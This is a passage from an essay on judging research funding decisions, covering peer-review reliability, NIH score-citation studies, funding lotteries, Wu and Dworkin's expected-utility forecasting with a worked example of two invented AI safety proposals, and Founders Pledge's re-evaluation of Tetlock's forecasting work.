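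Nicholas Graves and colleagues (2011) took 2,705 proposals to Australia's medical research council and repeatedly redrew the panel members' scores at random to see how often each proposal would have won funding. About 9 percent always won, 61 percent never did, and 29 percent won or lost depending on the draw. If UK AISI's first reading worked as well, most of the 700 proposals it rejected early would probably have lost with other reviewers too, and the doubtful rejections were near the cutoff.

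### Whether scores predict results

Several studies have compared NIH scores with what the funded researchers later published, and they disagree:

| Study | Funded grants | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Danthi and colleagues (2014) | 1,492 in heart and lung research | No association between scores and citations |
| Li and Agha (2015) | More than 130,000, from 1980 to 2008 | A score one standard deviation worse went with 15 percent fewer citations and 7 percent fewer papers |
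| Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) | 102,740 of the same grants, all scoring in the top fifth | Scores were poor at separating productive grants from unproductive ones |

Danielle Li and Leila Agha adjusted for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so the panels seem to have seen something in the proposals beyond the applicants' reputations. The third study used their data and did not really contradict them, because with more than 100,000 grants researchers can detect an effect far too small to help with any single decision.

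Suppose one grant in six earns more than 3.3 times the typical number of citations, a modest spread for research. If two grants' scores differ by one standard deviation, and the better score raises the typical number by the amount Li and Agha found, the better-scored grant will earn more citations only about 54 percent of the time. That advantage is useful across thousands of grants, but it is little better than a coin toss for a panel choosing between two good proposals.

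All three studies cover only funded work, because projects that were never carried out have no citations to count. The studies therefore can't measure how well panels reject bad proposals, which may be what panels do best. Citations are also a poor measure of value in prevention research. A paper proving that a popular safety method fails might prevent years of wasted effort but attract little attention, while a benchmark that AI companies like to quote will be cited even if it doesn't improve safety.

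Some funders use lotteries to choose among proposals. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done this since 2013 for Explorer Grant proposals that pass a basic check. A lottery also creates a comparison group, which prevention funders normally lack, because the winners and losers differ only by luck.

### Asking reviewers for forecasts

Ordinary reviewers give a score, and nobody can later say whether a 7 was right. Wu and Dworkin (2023), in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, want reviewers to make predictions that someone can check. For each possible result of a project, reviewers estimate its chance if the funder pays, its chance if the funder doesn't, and its scientific and social impact on scales from 1 to 10. Each extra point doubles the impact, because a few projects in science matter far more than the rest. In outline:

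impact = (2^science + 2^social) / 2

gain from funding = impact × (chance if funded − chance if not funded)

Reviewers can add up the values of a project's results if those values are separate, but when one milestone builds on another, they should count the later one only for the value it adds.

Here are two invented proposals that cost the same. One team offers a new test suite for AI models. The other wants to develop an untried method of detecting hidden goals in AI models, and would produce a useful dataset along the way:

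| | Test suite | Detection method | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific impact score | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Social impact score | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 64 | 640 | 32 |
| Chance if funded | 80% | 15% | 70% |
| Chance if not funded | 60% | 2% | 10% |
| Gain from funding | 12.8 | 83.2 | 19.2 |

The second proposal is worth 102.4, eight times as much as the test suite, although it will probably not achieve its main goal. Reviewers can also split the 15 percent into a 30 percent chance that such a method is possible and a 50 percent chance that this team would find it if it is. This helps two reviewers see whether they disagree about the method's feasibility or the team's ability.

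The ranking depends heavily on the scale. A reviewer who multiplied the raw scores by the probabilities would get about 4.8 for the test suite and 1.4 for the detection method. On the doubling scale, scoring both impacts one point too high doubles each impact estimate.

Wu and Dworkin tried the approach on life-science proposals, using Metaculus to forecast two results per proposal. To keep the exercise short, they assumed that nothing would happen without the funding. This was reasonable for these proposals, which described work that neither universities nor companies usually take on. In the example, however, the same assumption would raise the test suite's figure from 12.8 to 51.2.

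Within a few years, a funder could score the forecasts of success and learn which reviewers to trust, much as Coefficient Giving does with its staff's forecasts about grants. The impact scores are harder to check. Wu and Dworkin planned to have a panel of specialists rate each project's impact after it ended. The panel could judge a gene-sequencing tool by who uses it, but for the detection method it would have to guess how much the method lowers the risk from AI, just as the reviewers did at the start.

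### Founders Pledge and Tetlock's research

Research on forecasting existential risk is itself a program without an observable outcome. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommended Tetlock's work in November 2020 and later reviewed the decision. It had initially said that the project would probably fail to find usable tools for forecasting global catastrophes, but that success could be extremely valuable.

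Founders Pledge's *Re-evaluating Prof. Philip Tetlock's forecasting work on existential risk* describes how staff read recent research, including critics of superforecasting, and asked what had changed in the project, the world and their own knowledge. Tetlock told them that his team had raised money elsewhere and could use more. The team had finished a paper on reciprocal scoring that Founders Pledge had helped to fund. The British government had started a forecasting platform and American intelligence officials were planning one. Staff decided that this interest didn't make their own money less necessary, because the government platforms used Tetlock's older methods. They renewed the recommendation as a high-risk, high-reward bet.

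Many funders skip that last check, on counterfactual impact. The rest of the evidence was a completed output, follow-on funding and official interest, and part of it came from the grantee. Founders Pledge also changed its theory of change. It no longer thought the project's value depended on long-range forecasting, because superforecasters could help officials compare policies a few months ahead during a crisis. The new argument is more plausible than the old one, given how little anyone knows about long-range accuracy. But if a funder finds a new reason to support a project whenever the old one weakens, it will never stop supporting it.

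The original warning about usable tools would make a better test, and the 2022 tournament provides some evidence on it. Clancy found the tournament's forecasts usable enough to build an analysis for a major funder on them, and he called them the gold standard for estimating future biological risks. But the tournament had not settled which group to believe, so he had to carry two sets of figures through the whole analysis, though he eventually leaned toward the superforecasters.
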